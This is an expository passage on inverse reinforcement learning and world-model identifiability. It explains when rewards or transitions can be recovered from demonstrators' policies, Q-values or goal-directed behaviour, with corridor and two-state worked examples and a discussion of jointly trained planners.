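### One demonstrator in a known environment

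Suppose the observer knows the transitions and the discount and wants to find the reward. A strictly optimal demonstrator reveals only which action is best in each state. Most of the theorems therefore assume a softly optimal demonstrator, who maximises reward plus λ times the randomness (entropy) of its choices. It takes every action sometimes, with probability

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

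where V is a smoothed version of the maximum. The ratio of two actions' probabilities therefore shows how much better one is than the other.

Cao and colleagues prove that one such policy is compatible with any value function. For every choice of numbers v(s), exactly one reward function produces both the policy π and the values v:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The terms in v are potential-based shaping with the potential −v, so the policy determines the reward only up to shaping. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so n numbers remain free. Kang traces the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of how people make repeated choices. Observing the policy for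 longer doesn't help, since the formula already assumes that the observer knows π exactly.

Econometricians usually solve this problem by treating the reward of one action in each state as known. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, that action was buying a new engine, whose cost was part of the model. If the known reward is zero, v is the only unknown in the formula for that action, and the formula has a single solution because the discount is below 1. Solving for v then determines the other rewards.

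Restricting the form of the reward can also be enough. If the reward in the five-cell corridor depends only on the cell the robot enters, any shaping term must also depend only on that cell, which is possible only when the potential is constant. So if the observer knows that the discount is 0.5, one softly optimal policy fixes the reward map up to a constant. The corridor's alternative maps fitted equally well because each was paired with a different discount.

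### A second environment or a second discount

An action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows. Changing the discount or the transitions changes this combination, which helps separate the immediate reward from the later value.

With a discount of 0.5, moving right from D is better than moving left by 1.5 under both the corridor's true rewards and the shaped rewards that gave 0 for every move right and a penalty for every move left. With a discount of 0.9, the gap is 1.9 under the true rewards but still 1.5 under the shaped ones. This difference would show in how rarely a slightly random demonstrator moved left.

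Cao and colleagues state the general condition for two environments with the same states and actions. One has transitions P and discount γ, and the other has P̃ and γ̃. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. Two softly optimal demonstrators with the same reward, one in each environment, then determine that reward up to an added constant.

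The proof starts by subtracting one demonstrator's reward formula from the other's. The reward cancels, leaving nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values. Any two solutions differ by a pair w, w̃ that satisfies the equation above, so the condition determines one of the value functions up to a constant. That value function and its policy then give the reward. The constant can't be recovered because it never affects behaviour.

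*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run. If both demonstrators face the same transitions and differ only in their discounts, the test is to subtract each action's transition matrix from that of a reference action and stack the differences into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank n − 1.

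The five-cell corridor passes this test, but a ring of four numbered cells fails it if the robot must step left or right every time. On the ring, the robot stands on an even-numbered cell at every second step whatever it does, so a bonus for even cells doesn't affect its choices under any discount. The corridor avoids this problem because its end walls let the robot stay where it is.

A third demonstrator in another environment can help when two are not enough, but sometimes no number of demonstrators can identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is the case whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the robot's actions and of the rest of the state. For example, demonstrators can't reveal a bonus for sunny days because they can't affect the weather.

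A deadline can replace a second environment, as it did for the controller with two moves left. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the final payoff, changes in a demonstrator's policy as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. A deadline of five moves is enough for a corridor robot that starts in E.

These results assume that the policies are known exactly. When the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as the set of rewards that fit it, so further feedback can rule rewards out but never add any. When several rewards still fit all the feedback, Lazzati and Metelli choose the decision with the smallest worst-case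 loss across those rewards.

### Known rewards and unknown transitions

Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, considers the opposite problem, where the observer chooses the rewards and sees which actions are optimal but doesn't know the transitions. Even if the observer sees the optimal actions for every reward r(s, a), more than one transition model can fit.

Let P(s, a) be the row of next-state probabilities for action a in state s, and let e(s) be the row with a 1 for state s and 0 elsewhere. Batra proves that a second model Q always has the same optimal actions as P exactly when

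Q(s, a) = [ P(s, a) + (1/γ) e(s)(L − I) ] L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L whose rows each sum to one. (Here Q stands for a transition model, not for Q-values.) The same L applies to every state, action and reward, and it converts the values under P into those under Q. The term containing e(s) shifts all the actions in a state by the same amount, so it cancels whenever one compares them.

Batra's two-state example has two actions, a discount of 0.8 and a matrix L with rows (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). For instance, this L connects the following two models.

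| | Chance that the next state is 1, model P | Chance that the next state is 1, model Q |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, action a | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| State 0, action b | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| State 1, action a | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| State 1, action b | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Suppose each step that begins in state 1 gives a reward of 1. The best policy takes action a in state 0 and action b in state 1. States 0 and 1 are worth 3.24 and 4.40 under P, but 3.13 and 4.17 under Q. In both models, action a is still better than b by 0.417 in state 0, and b is better than a by 0.25 in state 1. The models agree in this way for every other reward r(s, a), so the best actions are always the same under both, even though the models predict different futures.

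With n states and m actions in each, a transition model has mn(n − 1) free numbers. Near a model whose probabilities are all above zero, the family of indistinguishable models has n(n − 1) dimensions, which is 1/m of the total. In the two-state example, that is two dimensions out of four. Batra warns that 1/m compares dimensions and doesn't measure how much information is missing. Still, more actions give more comparisons, which leave false models a smaller share of the dimensions.

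Rewards that also depend on the next state usually remove the ambiguity. To distinguish the two models in the table, one could give a reward of 6 when action a in state 0 leads to state 1, −14 when it leads back to state 0, and 0 for every other transition. Under P, the expected reward for a is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 14 = 0, so a and b are equally good. Under Q, it is 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 14 = 1, so a is better. This kind of test works for any state with at least two actions. The transitions from a state with only one action can remain undetermined, but only in special cases.

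Rewards that depend only on the state reveal the least about the transitions. In another of Batra's two-state examples, action b is more likely than action a to lead to state 1 from either state. The optimal action then depends only on which state has the higher reward, so the observer learns nothing about how much more likely b is than a to lead to state 1. The reward map of a value iteration network also depends only on the state.

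### Transitions recovered from Q-values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, assume that the observer can see an agent's Q-values as well as its policy, and knows the discount and the reward for each goal. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already rearranged the Bellman equation to extract dynamics from a value function. For each goal g, Letcher and colleagues write it as

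Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g), where M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

Everything except P is known, so each goal supplies one linear equation for the transitions of each action.

If the transitions are deterministic, one goal is usually enough. In the corridor, moving into A, B, C, D or E is worth 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2, so a move worth 0.5 must lead to C. This works because the five numbers differ. If the goal were C, moves into B and D would be worth the same, so the observer couldn't tell them apart. Letcher and colleagues prove that such ties almost never occur when the rewards are arbitrary numbers, but ties are common in mazes with a single rewarded cell.

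If the transitions are random, the observer generally needs as many goals as there are states. If each move can lead to only N known states, N − 1 goals with arbitrary rewards are enough. Extra discounts can't replace extra goals in this case, although a second discount can be enough to determine the reward when the transitions are known. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any number of states from four upwards, some environments have transitions that can't be determined using any single reward, even if the observer sees the Q-values for every policy and every discount.

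P-learning extracts a transition model from an agent's Q-values by adjusting the model until it satisfies the Bellman equation for those values. In a simulated building with four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the transitions almost perfectly when moves were reliable. With wind it took four goals, and with random teleporting it took 20.

In another experiment, an agent controlling a simulated two-jointed arm was trained on four goals that depended only on the position of the arm's fingertip. The extracted model was very accurate, although the agent's Q-values were not. Policies trained entirely inside this model were almost optimal at new tasks, including reaching a target speed.

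No theorem covers recovery from so few goals in that task, so some of the accuracy may come from the extraction method. When the goals don't determine the transitions, the simplest form of P-learning returns the fitting model closest to its starting guess, much as gradient descent did with the corridor's reward and discount. Letcher and colleagues also trained one agent to reach positions in the MountainCar task and another to reach speeds, and the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as evidence that agents with different goals contain similar models. But the two models also shared most of their errors, and those shared errors might come from the extraction method.

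### Agents that meet many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) requires neither rewards nor Q-values. It assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

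An observer can then learn a transition probability by offering the agent bets. Suppose the question is how often action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent has to return to s and take the action n times. It can succeed either by getting s′ at most r times or by getting it more than r times, and its actions show which of these it is pursuing. As r increases, a good agent switches from the second option to the first near the typical number of successes. The switching point therefore reveals the probability P, with an error of at most

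√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent when the depth is 51 and the true probability is 0.5. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes reveals nothing useful about these probabilities.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as they learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) studies settings outside the original assumptions.

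### When rewards and transitions are both free

Each of these results relies on knowledge that a jointly trained planner may not have.

| What the observer knows | What the observer sees | What this determines |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions and discount | One softly optimal policy | The reward, up to shaping |
| Two value-distinguishing environments | A softly optimal policy in each, for the same reward | The reward, up to a constant |
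| Every reward r(s, a), and the discount | Optimal actions | The transitions, up to the matrix L |
| Rewards for enough goals, and the discount | Q-values and policies | The transitions |
| The agent's goals | Near-optimal behaviour | Approximate transitions |

The theorems also fix the names of the states, whereas an encoder is free to recode its hidden state.

Most of what the theorems guarantee is lost when the rewards and the transitions are both free. The reward formula for a softly optimal policy works with any transition model, even a wrong one. Suppose an encoder outputs a reward for every cell and move, as in QMDP-net, and the planner's transition part has left and right swapped. In cell C of the corridor, the transition part predicts that moving right leads to B, which has a value of 0.5, and moving left leads to D, which has a value of 2. If the encoder outputs rewards of 0.75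 for moving right and −0.75 for moving left, the planner still gets the correct Q-values, 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 for right and −0.75 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.25 for left. The encoder can make the same correction in every cell.

It can also do so for every other goal, so adding goals exposes the swapped transitions only if something limits the rewards the encoder can produce for each goal.

One such limit is a reward map with one number per cell. In a grid of 25 cells with four moves, a softly optimal policy for one goal gives three independent numbers per cell, or 75 in total. Each goal adds 25 unknown rewards, which leaves 50 numbers to constrain the transitions. A general transition model for this grid has 2,400 free numbers, so 48 goals would give as many equations as unknowns. If the reward instead had a number for every cell and move, each goal would add 100 unknowns and only 75 equations, so adding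 goals would widen the gap.

Some of the equations may repeat others, as they do on the ring, so this count is not a proof. But it shows why training on many goals should narrow the choice when the transition weights stay the same and the map has few numbers. Training on different layouts should help too, because a correction that suits one arrangement of walls will usually fail in another unless the encoder is deep enough to recalculate it.

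Even with training on many layouts and goals, the jointly trained network of Shah and colleagues learned reward maps that were useless to other planners, and QMDP-net learned false transitions. The theorems on rewards assume that behaviour comes from solving the Bellman equation exactly, but neither network has to calculate its actions that way.

### A model in the behaviour and a model in a part

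Even if a theorem lets us recover the true transitions from a network's behaviour, it doesn't show which part of the network contains them. The corridor planner with swapped transitions has the correct Q-values. An observer who applies the method of Letcher and colleagues with the task's real rewards finds that moving right from C is worth 1, which matches moving into D. The observer correctly concludes that the robot moves right, but the planner's own transition part predicts B.

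There is no contradiction, because the Q-values come from the whole network. To correct for the swapped part, the encoder must contain information about where moves really lead, so the true transitions are implicit in it. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". Their method uses only the agent's choices, so it works on agents whose internals are private but can't distinguish two networks that make the same choices.

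Richens and colleagues contrast their approach with interpretability research, which looks for a model in a network's internal activity and then alters that activity to see whether behaviour changes accordingly. This research often trains a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of the world from the network. They point out that it can then be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both. Altering a planner's named parts directly requires no probe.

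For example, an engineer could add 10 to the reward for every move that enters A. With correct transitions and the original rewards, a robot in C would turn left and walk to A. In the swapped planner, moving right appears to be the highest-reward way to get from C to B. Moving right from C is now worth about 7.4 and moving left about 1.9, so the robot goes to D. It makes the same mistake there and moves to E, where it keeps trying to move right but stays in place.
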